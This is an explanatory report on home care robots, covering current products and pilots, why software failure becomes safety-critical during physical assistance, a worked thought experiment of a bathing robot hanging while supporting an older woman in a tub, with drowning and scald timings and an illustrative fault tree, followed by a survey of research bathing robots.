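# Home care robots: why software failure can kill, and what robustness requires

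## What is a home care robot, and when does safety depend on its software?

A home care robot helps a person, usually someone old, ill or disabled, with daily living in a private home. Daily living includes getting up, washing, dressing, eating, taking medicines and moving between rooms. In the United States, the oldest baby boomers turn 80 in 2026, while low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads keep home care aides scarce, according to a May Associated Press (AP) report carried by Newsday (2026). China had more than 320 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, 23% of its population, according to a report on robots in a nursing home by Global Times, a state-run newspaper.

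It is useful to sort home care robots by task, because whether bad software could kill someone depends mostly on what the robot does to the person, and much less on whether it has legs or a face.

### Four kinds of help

Some home care robots, such as ElliQ, a swiveling tabletop companion for older people, only talk and give reminders. Brian and Brenda Marquis, the couple in the AP report, have a robot designed to do more in their apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian, 59, has had a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012 and has dementia. Brenda, who uses a motorized wheelchair, looks after him and could not find enough paid help. Their robot, Robbie, is a Stretch 4, a thin wheeled machine made by the Californian company Hello Robot. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs it as a pilot with money from the National Institute on Aging.

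Several times a day, Robbie rolls out of a hallway, asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, and plays a workout video on its screen if he says yes. It prompts him to eat lunch, drink water and take his medicines. When he goes into the bathroom, it reminds him to wash, but he washes himself. Brenda says the robot has freed her from hours of daily work, and she now leaves her husband at home with it while she buys groceries. One couple's testimony from a trial in the laboratory's own town is weak evidence of benefit, but it does show how quickly a household comes to rely on such a robot.

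Other robots would watch over a person and raise an alarm if they fall or don't get up in the morning. In 2026, it is hard to find a clear example of a mobile robot doing this in a private home. The Stretch 4 comes close. Its software combines data from the robot's cameras and onboard sensors with data from other sensors around the home to work out where the robot is and who is in the room. An alarm could use the same information, but AP doesn't mention one.

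Other robots fetch and carry. A typical example is the Stretch 4, which has a telescoping gripper that can pick up a water bottle. Most of the new household robots also belong in this group. Their makers sell them to busy families rather than to patients, but someone who can no longer bend down to a laundry basket may want one too.

The last kind of help is physical assistance, in which the robot touches, holds, moves or washes the person. No robot in the AP report lifts, dresses or bathes anyone. The closest example is the Stretch 4, which holds out a bottle while somebody drinks through a straw. Researchers have studied physical assistance, though. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* summarizes a 2025 review in *Geriatric Nursing* of 41 studies on emotional support, communication, physical assistance and health management. The review found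 benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety.

These labels apply to tasks, not to whole robots. One Stretch 4 can give reminders, fetch objects and hold a drink in the same afternoon, and a software update could move a robot from a harmless task to a risky one without any change to its hardware.

### Who actually has one

AP found that, apart from robot vacuums, the closest thing many older Americans have to a caregiving robot is a smart speaker. Tabletop companions such as ElliQ come a little closer. The current Stretch went on sale in May 2026 and remains rare. The Marquis robot is in a pilot program.

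Home humanoids get most of the attention, and the best known is NEO, from the American company 1X. 1X's statement *NEO Factory* (April 30, 2026) reported 10,000 orders within five days of the October 2025 launch. The deposit is $200 and refundable, so that number reflects curiosity as much as demand. The company promised to ship the first robots to customers in 2026, but at the time it was sending new robots to its own staff for development and home testing. In October, Market Business News still described customer deliveries as a company plan. Buyers outside the United States will wait until 2027 at the earliest, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report.

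Many of the other robots are also still on preorder. Weave Robotics began taking preorders in July for Isaac 1. According to Popa's *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (2026), it is a wheeled robot without fingers that folds laundry and tidies up. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that it also makes beds. The Chinese company UBTECH told Global Times that it had more than 10,000 preorders for its U1 companion humanoids. Realbotix, of Las Vegas, is taking reservations for armless talking torsos that it expects to ship in 2027. None was available when New Atlas published *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* (2026).

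A few humanoids enter private homes as visitors. Tau Robotics brings a humanoid to clean San Franciscans' homes and charges by the hour, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Figure, also a Californian company, tested its robots on chores in 30 unfamiliar homes and published the results in September. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* rightly calls the test a research milestone and notes that the figures are the company's own. Unlike a private home, the Shenzhen nursing home in the Global Times report has staff nearby. It has used robots since 2019, and its current ones recite poems, lead tai chi, deliver necessities and fold clothes.

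NEO does basic chores by itself, and a person controls it remotely for the rest. 1X calls this remote control, or teleoperation, Expert Mode. The owner books a session, and an employee in the United States wearing a virtual-reality headset steers the robot through a task it has not learned. Lights on the robot's head change color while the employee is connected. In an early press trial that SMARTmania describes, a person was controlling NEO when it took over a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge, took two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

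A person often operates the robot. When the New Hampshire laboratory showed AP a robot bringing someone a drink, a robotics engineer was operating it. Figure, by contrast, says its robots worked through the 30 homes without direct human intervention.

A remote expert's availability matters more for safety than the headset they use. An expert who works by appointment can help with an awkward chore, but cannot catch a fault that appears at three in the morning, when nobody has booked a session.

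### Working well and failing safely

Engineers use precise terms for what can go wrong, which everyday speech tends to blur. A hazard is a possible source of harm. A pan of boiling water on the stove is a hazard even when nobody is near it. So is a 30-kilogram humanoid on two legs, because it can topple onto someone, which AP highlights as a danger for people with limited mobility. 1X deals with the stove hazard by blocking all cooking at first, which is crude and probably wise.

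Reliability is how often a system does its task as intended. If a robot is sent to fetch a bottle from the fridge 100 times and brings back the right one 95 times, its reliability at that task is 95%. Robustness is the ability to keep behaving acceptably when conditions, inputs or parts are not as expected. Suppose somebody has moved the bottle, the kitchen is dark and one camera has failed. A robust robot may well come back without the bottle, but it should still avoid running into a person standing in the dark.

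Some failures only spoil the task, but a dangerous failure removes a protection or creates a hazard. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is merely annoying until someone takes the battery out. If its sensor is dead, the failure is dangerous from the start, and nobody can tell by looking at the alarm.

A safe state is one the robot can stay in without endangering anyone. For a laundry robot, that might mean standing still with its arm down, clear of the doorway. A fail-safe machine goes to a safe state when something breaks, usually by stopping. In many gas stoves, for example, a sensor heated by the flame holds the gas valve open, so the gas shuts off if the flame goes out or the sensor breaks. A fail-operational machine keeps an essential function working after a fault, because stopping would be dangerous. For example, a wired smoke alarm with a backup battery keeps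 working in a power cut.

A robot can safely stop while holding a sock, but not while lifting a woman from her bed to her wheelchair. If its motors lock halfway, she is left hanging, and if they go slack, she falls.

Safety is different from reliability. A robot that never starts is safe but useless, and one that almost always works may still be lethal when it fails. Suppose two robots each help a man out of his chair every morning. The first succeeds on 90 mornings in 100, and on the other ten it doesn't start the lift and calls his daughter. The second succeeds on 99 and lets go of him halfway up on the other one. The second is much more reliable but less safe, because it drops him three or four times a year.

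We can't distinguish these two by success rate alone. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss maker of factory robots, advertises 98% reliability at handling cables, when the customer had asked for 90%. That figure is sensible to report for cables, but if the robot were handling people, we would need to know what happened in the other 2% of cases.

However, a robot that never starts is safe only if nobody depends on it. If Robbie stays on its charger while Brenda is out shopping, Brian may miss his lunch or his tablets, and there may be nobody else in the apartment to notice.

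### When the software becomes safety-critical

Software is safety-critical when a wrong or missing command can injure someone before anybody can notice, decide what to do and act. Human supervision can't prevent these injuries, so the protection has to come from the machine.

Francesco Stella, Embodied AI's chief executive, argues that people can review, reject or correct what a language model writes before they act on it, whereas a robot's wrong action has immediate physical consequences. His argument is sound, although he is using safety to sell a robot.

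When a reminder fails, there are usually hours to correct the mistake. If the robot doesn't remind Robbie to eat lunch, Brenda can put it right when she gets home. Medicines leave less room for error. A repeated reminder could lead a man with dementia to take a dose twice, and the harm depends on the drug and on how soon somebody next looks in. So whether a talking robot is harmless depends on another person being around often enough to catch its mistakes.

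An alarm robot's software is also safety-critical by the definition above, even though the robot may never touch anyone or even move. If it fails to raise the alarm after someone falls, nobody knows to help.

When a robot fetches and carries things, the time shrinks to seconds. It can spill hot tea, block a walking frame or fall over. For these tasks, though, the builder can make safety depend much less on software. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) describes NEO as soft-bodied and slow. Embodied AI puts the motors of its factory robot in the torso, so that the arms are light and give way on contact, and uses wheels because they are steadier than legs. The company says that safety comes from this construction, not from software that restrains the robot. This is a very good way to build a robot that carries towels.

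Soft, yielding hardware is not enough once the robot has to hold a person up. An arm that yields to every push cannot bear someone's weight, and Hindustan Times notes that a device strong enough for hard physical labor probably endangers people nearby. Soft covers still help, but software now controls how hard the robot grips, how fast it moves and when it lets go. It issues commands many times a second, faster than any relative or remote operator could check them.

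Makers already give software some of this responsibility. 1X says that NEO's onboard Nvidia computer runs AI for "safety-critical functions" as well as for perception and decision-making. Because the AI runs on the robot, those functions can keep working if the internet connection drops. The company mentions no separate, simpler controller that would take over if the computer malfunctioned. The lack of one would matter more in a robot that lifts people than in one that folds shirts.

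*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, including how a robot should handle hardware failures and falls. Cybersecurity, which the review groups with software robustness, got less attention. That emphasis may be tolerable for a robot that tidies a living room, but it is a poor fit for one that holds someone in a bath, because a command to stop can then be as dangerous as a command to move.

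## How could a software failure kill someone in the bath?

A home care robot might be bathing a woman in her eighties who can't sit up without help. She is lying back in warm water up to her collarbones, and nobody else is in the room. One of the robot's arms supports her shoulders while the other rinses her hair. Then the program that controls both arms hangs and stops sending commands, though the robot still has power and its lights are still on.

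This accident is a thought experiment of the kind robotics researchers use to look for dangers before anyone gets hurt. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), for example, ask readers to imagine that their elderly mother lives with a robot that fetches her drinks and gives her reminders, and to consider what could go wrong. A bath is more dangerous than a living room because a person can die there within minutes, even if the robot never hits, squeezes or drops them.

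### Freeze, let go or lift

What happens next depends on the motor controllers, the small circuits that drive the robot's joints. They may keep following the last command they received, whether that was to hold a position or to move at a certain speed. In the second case, an arm that was lowering her head slightly to rinse her hair would keep lowering it. A designer has to decide beforehand what the arm does when the commands stop.

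The usual fail-safe is to freeze. Brakes lock the joints, and the arm stays fixed under her shoulders. If somebody is in the next room, that may be enough. But she is wet and soapy, and if she slides sideways, a locked arm can't follow her. If the program hung while the arm was lowering her, the arm may already be at the waterline. She is also stuck in hot water. *冬の入浴中の事故に要注意！* (2025), a Japanese page of winter bathing advice from Yoichi's town newsletter, suggests soaking for no more than about ten minutes at 41°C or less. A frozen robot could keep her there for an hour, until someone comes and works out how to get her past the locked arm.

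Letting go is sensible when a robot has pinned someone against a wall, because the person can then push the arm away. But if the robot lets go of the woman in the bath, she slides underwater within a second or two.

Lifting her out is the hardest way to rescue her, and the robot would have to do it with its main program out of action. It would need to find her body, grip wet skin, carry her weight over a hard rim and put her down somewhere. Lifting her quickly could also make her faint in midair. The Yoichi newsletter explains that water presses on a bather's body, and that when the bather stands up suddenly, the pressure vanishes, the blood vessels widen and less blood reaches the brain.

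None of these responses is a safe state while she is in deep water and can't hold herself up. Freezing would have been safe ten minutes earlier, when she was sitting in her wheelchair beside the tub, and it would be safe again once the tub was empty. The safe state depends on the water as much as on the arm, so a designer who thinks only about the arm will miss the easiest way to reach it, which is to drain the tub.

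A damaged robot could still raise her shoulders by ten centimeters, hold them there, sound an alarm and let the water out. This fail-operational behavior requires far less than a full lift.

### How long she has

If the arm lets go, her survival depends on how quickly someone or something can get her face back above the water. Tipton and Montgomery (2021) reviewed the evidence on how long each stage of drowning takes in *The experience of drowning*.

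| Time under water | What happens | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 45–60 seconds | Most people reach the limit of holding their breath in warm water | Laboratory tests |
| About 75 seconds | The person loses consciousness, on average | Estimate from volunteers' oxygen levels |
| About 130 seconds | Blood pressure collapses | Experiments on dogs |
| About 4 minutes 20 seconds | Blood pressure reaches zero | Experiments on dogs |
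| 6 minutes | 88% of people with good outcomes had spent less time under water than this | Records of drowning incidents |

The review concentrates on cold water, and the estimate of 75 seconds comes from volunteers in immersion suits who practiced escaping from a sunken helicopter at 5°C and 15°C. A bath is warmer and the woman is moving less, so she uses oxygen more slowly. The review assumes that a 70-kilogram person has about 1,700 milliliters of usable oxygen and passes out when half of it is gone. At rest in water at 28°C, the warmest case the review lists, people use about 500 milliliters a minute. By that rough calculation, she would have about 100 seconds if her lungs were full, but she slips under in the middle of a sentence, without taking a deep breath. The lungs hold some 40% of the oxygen, so if water replaces the air in them, she has only about 60 seconds.

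Restarting the robot's computer is too slow to be relied on to save her. A separate monitor can detect within a fraction of a second that a program has stopped responding, but the restart itself might take a minute. If the robot then needs 30 seconds to find her and raise her head, she will have been underwater for a minute and a half and will probably be unconscious.

A daughter in the kitchen could reach the bather in 20 seconds if she knew something was wrong, but she may well hear nothing. Tipton and Montgomery write that, in the most widely accepted description of drowning behavior, people neither call out nor wave. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency, in *年末年始、高齢者の事故に注意しましょう！* (2025), tells families to call out to an older bather if the bath goes on too long, or if they hear a sudden loud noise or no sound at all.

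An ambulance usually arrives too late. The fire service in Koriyama, Japan, counted 987 emergency calls for bath accidents over five years (*入浴中の事故による救急統計について*, 2024). In 303 of them, the person's heart and breathing had stopped, and 209 of those people were clearly dead when the crew arrived. Many had probably been lying there for some time before anyone checked on them, so a robot that called at once would get better results. But few ambulances can arrive within six minutes of a call, let alone 75 seconds.

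### Hot water, hidden faces and fainting

The robot could also burn her if its program hangs while the hot tap is running, or if a faulty sensor reports 40°C when the water is at 55°C. CIPHE's *Burns and scalds*, a safety guide from a British plumbing institute, notes that homes store hot water at about 60°C and that it comes out of the tap at about 55°C. Medical Algorithms' *thermal burn scalding from hot water exposure* lists how long water takes to cause a second- or third-degree burn.

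| Water temperature | Time to a second- or third-degree burn |
|---|---|
| 44°C | 6.4 hours |
| 46°C | 82 minutes |
| 48°C | 18 minutes |
| 50°C | 4.9 minutes |
| 52°C | 88 seconds |
| 55°C | 23 seconds |
| 59°C | 6.6 seconds |

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has a similar chart of burn times, based on Harvard studies from 1946. The version reproduced in a water-heater vendor's *TECHNICAL BULLETIN* gives five minutes at 50°C and 25 seconds at 55°C. Some people burn faster than others. The Government of South Australia's *Hot water safety* says water at 60°C causes a third-degree burn in five seconds for an adult and one second for a child.

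Near 44°C, each extra degree roughly halves the time it takes to scald, which is why official limits for care are so strict. HSE's *Scalding and burning*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets a maximum of 44°C when a vulnerable person's whole body goes into the water. It adds that many scalding accidents have been fatal, mostly during bathing or showering. South Australian law allows up to 50°C at ordinary bathroom taps. That is reasonable for people who can get out, because they wouldn't stay in painfully hot water for five minutes. The woman in the tub can't get out quickly, and a robot arm across her lap would make it harder. NHS Lothian's *Safer Bathing Showering and Surface Temperature Procedure* (2023), written for Scottish hospitals and care services, tells staff to consider whether a lifting aid limits the person's movement in the bath and whether they can call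 for help.

Steam fogs the robot's cameras, and foam can cover the woman's mouth and nose. Software that tracks people often estimates the position of body parts it can't see, so it may place her face just above the water even if it is underwater. If the robot can't confirm that her mouth and nose are clear, it has to act as if they aren't. In a foamy bath that would mean constant false alarms, so the household should avoid bubble bath.

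Fainting is harder to detect, because someone enjoying a warm bath may also be quiet and still, with her eyes closed. It is also common. In *Accidents Associated with Bathing in Home Care Services for the Aged*, Hayasaka, Okayama and colleagues (2007) collected 130 accidents from Japanese welfare councils whose staff help older people bathe. Loss of consciousness was the most frequent symptom, with 42 cases.

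Drowning is hard to detect with sensors. *Wearable Pulse Oximeter for Swimming Pool Safety* describes a device that measures heart rate and blood oxygen to detect drowning. It works only once the swimmer has stopped moving, because struggling disturbs the measurement. By then the person is unconscious, and at most 60 seconds remain before lack of oxygen threatens the brain. Stillness is a warning sign in a pool, but people normally lie still in a bath, so a robot would have to rely on the oxygen reading or keep talking to the bather, as the Consumer Affairs Agency recommends to families. If she doesn't answer, the robot should raise her head before finding out why, although a woman who is deaf or has dementia will often fail to answer when nothing is wrong.

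Finally, the robot might leave because the doorbell rings or her husband calls for his tablets, and the program that ranks its tasks puts the new request first. The woman could then drown even though every component works. She might also send the robot out herself because she wants privacy. Robohub's *Reader poll* (2014) asked readers how much control a bathing robot should have, and noted that such a robot could offer dignity in a private activity. If a person can stay upright alone, the robot should leave when she tells it to. For those who can't, NHS Lothian has a rule for human staff that people at high risk need full supervision throughout and nobody may leave them alone in the bathroom. A robot's task scheduler needs the same rule, in a form that no other request can override.

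### What baths already do

Many older people die in the bath even when no robot is involved. The best figures come from Japan, where people soak up to the neck in deep, hot tubs. The Consumer Affairs Agency reports that 7,776 people drowned in bathtubs there in 2024, 7,363 of them aged 65 or over. That is more than three times the number of people that age who died in traffic accidents. *Drowning and Submersion Deaths in Bathtubs and Associated Factors* (Tai, Obayashi and colleagues, 2025) found 99,930 bathtub drownings at home in Japanese death certificates from 1995 to 2020, with about nine times as many in January as in August.

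Tai and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 18,000 bath-related deaths a year in Japan, which includes heart attacks and strokes as well as drownings. Doctors can't always tell these apart, because often nobody saw what happened and autopsies are rare. Ichikawa's *家族形態別にみた高齢者の入浴事故対策* reports that 1,556 people aged 65 or over died while bathing in central Tokyo in 2022. Officials attributed 1,231 of those deaths to illness and only 170 to drowning. Yet Tai and colleagues cite Tokyo autopsies that found signs of inhaled water in 79% of the bath-related deaths examined. A likely explanation is that in many cases the person falls ill or faints first and then drowns. If so, a robot that just kept people's faces out of the water might save many of them, though not those whose hearts had already stopped.

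Drowning accidents are also often fatal for older people. In a Korean government survey covering five years, 51.4% of the 148 people aged 70 or over who had drowning accidents died, according to Seoul Shinmun's *바다보다 무서운 목욕탕…노인 익수 환자 절반 숨져* (2026). Public bathhouses, where other people are usually around, were among the main sites.

It is unclear whether a human helper prevents these deaths. Tai and colleagues found only 995 bathtub drownings in residential institutions over the same 26 years, about a hundredth of the number at home, but far more people live at home, so the difference doesn't by itself show that helpers prevent drownings. Regions with more care facilities for older people had slightly lower death rates, although a regional comparison can't show that the facilities were the reason. The number of people who used home bathing services made no clear difference.

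The human caregivers a robot would replace don't prevent all bathing accidents either. Of the 130 accidents that Hayasaka and colleagues collected in 1999, 14 ended in death, six of them during the bath itself. The survey also recorded ten falls, but not how many involved a hoist or bath lift. It includes only accidents that staff remembered and chose to report, and has no count of baths without accidents, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from it.

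### A small fault tree

A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. The one below covers the accident in which the robot lets go of the woman in the bath. Its numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

```
Woman drowns: 5 in 10 million baths
└─ all of these happen
   ├─ Robot stops supporting her: 1 in 100,000
   │  └─ both of these happen
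   │     ├─ Control program hangs: 1 in 10,000
   │     └─ Backup fails to hold her: 1 in 10
   ├─ She slips under: 1 in 10
   └─ Nobody rescues her in time: 1 in 2
```

The program hangs once in 10,000 baths. A backup is supposed to take over and hold the bather up, but it fails one time in ten, so she loses her support once in 100,000 baths. In one in ten of those cases she slips under, and half of those times nobody comes in time. That works out to 5 deaths in 10 million baths.

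Japan has roughly 36 million people aged 65 or over. If each of them bathed every day, the 7,363 drownings in 2024 would amount to 5 or 6 deaths per 10 million baths. This one fault in our imaginary robot would therefore add about as much risk as bathing already carries for an older person in Japan. The robot may also prevent some of the existing deaths, but a family would be right to want a much safer one.

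The multiplication is valid only if the backup's failures are unrelated to the hang. Suppose that, to save money, the manufacturer runs the backup program on the same computer as the control program. When the computer hangs, the backup always hangs too. Its chance of failing rises from 1 in 10 to 1, and the risk rises tenfold, to 5 deaths in a million baths.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event disables several protections that looked independent. Even if only one hang in five also disabled the backup, the backup would fail 28% of the time instead of 10%, and the risk would almost triple. Things other than a shared computer can also cause it. Steam can obscure the view of two cameras at once, a splash can short out a power supply that two controllers share, and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. The diagram may look the same as before, with one box for the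 control program and another for the backup, and no sign that both depend on one piece of hardware.

The same computer may also have to sound the alarm. If it hangs, the daughter in the kitchen never learns that anything is wrong. With no backup and no alarm, the chance of a death rises to 1 in 100,000 baths, 20 times the original figure, even though the program hangs no more often than before.

Trust in the robot gradually weakens the same protection. The 1 in 2 chance that somebody comes assumes that people stay within earshot, but they have less reason to once the robot has worked perfectly for a year. Brenda Marquis already goes shopping while a robot keeps her husband company. Infant bath seats raise a similar worry, because a seat that holds a baby upright makes it easy for a parent to step out for a minute, although the baby is hardly safer alone in it. *Development of prevention strategies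 against bath-related deaths* notes that American bath deaths are most common among children under five, who mostly drown while playing in the tub. If nobody stays nearby during robot baths, the risk in the fault tree doubles, even though the robot hasn't changed.

A larger fault tree would have separate branches for scalding, a face hidden from the robot, fainting, and a robot that walks away. A better backup computer would not help with most of these, because a robot can mistake a faint for a nap even when its computers are working.

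### Protections that need no software

Some protections work whatever the robot's program is doing and don't rely on anyone's good habits. Not relying on habits matters a lot. Japanese authorities have long urged people to take shorter, cooler baths, but according to *Forecasting daily bathtub-drowning mortality in Japan*, there is no evidence that this advice has led to a statistically significant drop in bath-related deaths.

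A thermostatic mixing valve protects against scalding, though not drowning. It blends hot and cold water to a set temperature before the water leaves the tap, and CIPHE notes that most such valves have their own failsafe mechanism. The University of Nottingham and Glasgow Housing Association tested the valves with more than 120 families with young children, giving one group a valve set to 45°C at most. Building Products' *Balancing act*, a trade article, reports that the valves significantly reduced the risk of scalding. Serious scalds are too rare for many to occur in a trial of that size, but cooler water at the tap is strong evidence by itself, because water takes much longer to burn skin at lower temperatures. With a valve set to 43°C, the water won't burn the bather during any normal bath, even if the robot leaves the tap running, misreads its sensor or hangs.

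A seat with a high back and side supports makes her less likely to slip under. Suppose it lowers that chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The risk then falls tenfold, to 5 in 100 million baths. Even with the badly placed backup, it only returns to the original 5 in 10 million, so the seat makes up for a serious mistake in the computer design. A belt would hold her more firmly, but it could also trap her in hot water or keep a rescuer from pulling her out, so it needs a release that a frightened relative can find under foam.

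An automatic drain protects against drowning by removing the water. The Consumer Affairs Agency advises bathers who feel faint to let the water out before they lose consciousness, and a drain could do this for people who can't reach the plug. It must not wait for a command from the program that has just hung. A spring can push the drain open while an electric signal holds it shut, so that the tub empties if the signal is lost. A false alarm would leave the bather cold and waste some hot water, which are small drawbacks for a safety measure.

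Draining the tub takes time, however. Suppose the tub is 1.4 meters long and half a meter wide, and the water has to fall by 10 centimeters to uncover her face. The drain must remove about 70 liters, a little less with her in the tub, which takes about two minutes at 35 liters a minute. If she goes under just as the drain opens, she will probably be unconscious before her face is clear, and she will need someone to get her breathing again. But if the arm freezes when the program hangs, it only has to hold her for those two minutes, so freezing is quite a good response when the tub is draining, though it was a poor one when the tub stayed full.

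The simplest protection is to put less water in the tub. The woman can then slump further before her face goes under, and there is less water to drain. But someone who rolls onto her side or falls forward can still drown in very little water. In *なぜ80代女性は｢顔が浸からない風呂｣で溺死したのか* (2026), the Japanese forensic pathologist Iino describes a woman in her eighties who drowned in a bath too shallow to cover her face. Using a shower chair instead would avoid nearly all standing water, but many people don't want a shower. Hayasaka and colleagues write that older Japanese people are satisfied only by a soak up to the neck, so a robot that is safe with 15 centimeters of water will eventually be asked to fill the tub.

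## What do existing robots for bathing, lifting and feeding do, and how are they kept safe?

Most research robots for bathing wipe a person's skin with a damp cloth or a little running water while the person lies on a bed or sits on a seat, outside a tub. Nobody can drown that way, and the robot can usually stop at any moment without hurting anyone. The task itself makes these robots much safer, whatever software they run, but tests of them tell us little about holding a person up in deep water.

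### RABBIT, a robot for bed baths

In *RABBIT*, Madan, Valdez and colleagues (2024) describe a robot arm at Cornell University that gives bed baths. As far as they know, it is the first robot to wash, rinse and dry a person by itself.

The person lies face up on a hospital bed. An overhead camera finds the positions of their joints, and the robot arm moves its tool above the person's forearm, where it takes a color picture and a thermal picture. A neural network then labels each part of the pictures as background, dry skin, water or soap. Suds are easy to see in color, but wet skin looks much like dry skin. Wet skin shows up better in the thermal picture because the water is cooler than the skin.

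To train the network, the researchers photographed people's arms and a nursing manikin's arm, which they painted in six skin shades and warmed to skin temperature. They scored each network by how well the areas it labeled overlapped with areas people had outlined by hand. For water, a network that used only color scored 75%, and the best one that also used heat scored 79%. Training that one on blurry thermal pictures and then sharp ones raised its score to 89%. The water on the manikin was about 20°C, which is too cold for a comfortable wash. Warmer water would be closer to skin temperature and probably harder to detect.

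A mistake at this stage mostly means the task is done poorly. If the network fails to detect some soap, the soap stays on the arm and may irritate the skin.

The robot's movements follow nursing advice. It washes by spreading soap up and down the arm in one continuous path. It rinses with straight strokes in one direction, so the front edge of the sponge collects soap while the back edge squeezes out water. It dries by patting, lifting the tool between touches, because some patients' skin blisters and tears easily.

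Both software and hardware limit how hard the robot presses. The controller runs a thousand times a second, and once the tool touches skin, holding the chosen force takes priority over reaching the planned height. The cheap sensors in the robot's fingertips can be noisy, so the researchers also built Scrubby, a tool with two plates, four soft springs between them, and sponges underneath. The springs give way even if a sensor is wrong, and they would also do so if the program hung, at least until they were fully compressed.

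Movement is a bigger problem because RABBIT works out the person's posture only once, at the start. It takes about three seconds to interpret its pictures and then follows a planned path. Madan and colleagues write that coping with tremors will require planning that reacts as the person moves.

Twelve people tried it. Eleven had no mobility limitations and were 24 years old on average. The other was 45 and had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. The researchers first lifted each person's wrist and let it drop, so the able-bodied participants could learn to keep the arm limp. They also adjusted the force to each person's liking. Every participant then went through each step three times and had one complete wash. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the whole system 4.83 for comfort and 4.33 for performance. The researchers assume that an expert human caregiver would have scored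 5, but no caregiver washed anyone for comparison.

The participant with multiple sclerosis held their arm palm down, a position the researchers hadn't prepared for, but the robot still completed all three steps. The participant's main complaint was that soap and water stayed on the underside of the arm.

### Feeling skin through a wet cloth

A camera can't see an arm under a washcloth, so some researchers use capacitive sensing instead. An electrode creates a weak electric field, and because the human body conducts electricity, the reading changes as skin comes closer. This works through wet fabric and lets a robot follow a moving limb before pressing on it.

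Erickson, Clever and colleagues (2019), in *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing*, put six copper electrodes above a washcloth and had a robot wipe colored powder off people's limbs. It removed all the visible powder from the arm in seven of eight trials and from the leg in six of eight. The robot's joints yielded when pushed, and it stopped if the force exceeded a limit. That limit was 10 newtons, about the weight of a liter of water, when the robot pulled a sleeve onto an arm. The researchers doubled it to 20 for washing, reasoning that a soft cloth spreads the force. The average force during washing stayed below 6 newtons. That is gentle, but the participants were young, and people with fragile skin may need a lower limit.

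The software was trained on data from one person's limbs. Erickson and colleagues warn that it may not work on very large or very small limbs, and that jewelry can disturb the readings.

One of the researchers, Charles Kemp, cofounded Hello Robot, whose Stretch 4 works in the Marquis apartment. *SkinGrip* (Liu, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2024) describes a bed-bath tool carried by an earlier Stretch. Its two soft fingers wrap around a limb and clean all sides at once. They removed 88.8% of the shaving cream from participants' arms and 81.4% from their legs, compared with 63.4% and 55.4% for a rigid, flat tool. Each participant's limb rested in a holder, and the researchers had set how tightly the fingers closed by asking what felt comfortable. All 12 participants preferred the soft fingers, although only five gave feeling safer as a reason.

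The fingers are thin and flexible, so most people could pull free if the program hung and left them closed. Someone with a paralyzed arm couldn't, so tests on able-bodied volunteers can miss this hazard. Liu and colleagues say they did not design the tool for showers or immersion.

Soft tools make people feel safer. In *A Study of Perceived Safety for Soft Robotics in Caregiving Tasks* (du Pasquier, Grannen and colleagues, 2025), a robot with a soft gripper swept a towel along visitors' arms three times. The share of people who gave robots the highest trust score rose from 21.3% before the demonstration to 39.6% after it. However, a five-minute demonstration with a towel is not a good reason to trust a robot with harder tasks. In tests on a mannequin's arm, the soft gripper pressed more lightly and evenly than a rigid one. This is better evidence of safety, though each gripper was tested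 only three times.

A robot can also be too small to do much harm. Liu, Patil and colleagues' *Characterization of a Meso-Scale Wearable Robot for Bathing Assistance* (2022) describes a 63-gram robot that crawls along the arm, pulling a strip of cloth behind it. In a test, it removed 94% of the powder applied to one experimenter's forearm.

### Copying human caregivers

Nursing guidelines describe how caregivers should give a bed bath, which may differ from what they actually do. For *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026), Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues recorded three clinicians wiping six volunteers with wet wipes. The clinicians wore gloves with 65 pressure sensors each, and cameras tracked their hands and the volunteers' bodies.

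The volunteers moved a lot, partly because the wiping pushed them. When a clinician used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand that steadied the volunteer. Most bathing robots imitate only the wiping hand, so the research has mostly covered the easier half of the job and not the steadying that the imaginary woman in the bath depends on.

The researchers then had a robot arm with a soft hand repeat some of the movements on a mannequin's back, at a twentieth of the original speed. At first the arm simply replayed them, and because the computer model of the mannequin didn't quite match the real one, the hand sometimes lost contact and sometimes pressed hard enough to make the mannequin shake.

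To fix this, they put a pressure-sensing glove on the robot. The arm moved inward when the total pressure was lower than the clinician's had been and backed off when it was higher. The shaking nearly stopped, but friction sometimes curled the robot's fingers under, which kept the glove from reaching the target pressure, so the controller drove the arm further into the mannequin. In the simpler version, the hand had continued along its path and the soft fingers had sprung back.

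The researchers sensibly repaired the fault they had seen by adding a time limit, after which the robot gives up on the target. A sensor stuck at zero could cause the same behavior, because the controller can't distinguish a broken sensor from a hand that isn't pressing hard enough.

Lakshmipathy and colleagues say their system isn't ready for human subjects, mainly because no existing method tracks a person's posture and body shape fast enough.

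### Showers and automatic baths

A seated shower is closer to an ordinary wash than a bed bath is, and it avoids deep water. Its main dangers are falls and scalds. Older adults need help with bathing or showering more often than with any other daily activity, according to *I-SUPPORT* (Zlatintsi, Dometios and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes a European bathing robot and reports that older people tested it at two clinical sites.

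I-SUPPORT has a motorized chair that helps the user sit down and stand up, and a soft robotic arm that showers them. According to *A robotic shower system*, pressure sensors detect when the machine touches the user's body. People can control the machine by speech, gestures or remote control.

Giving users more control made the washing worse. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, the water covered all of the target area when the robot arm poured it by itself, but only 50–60% when users helped to steer. Users were also less satisfied when they helped. In one of these tests, the robot rinsed the upper backs of 25 older adults who needed help with bathing.

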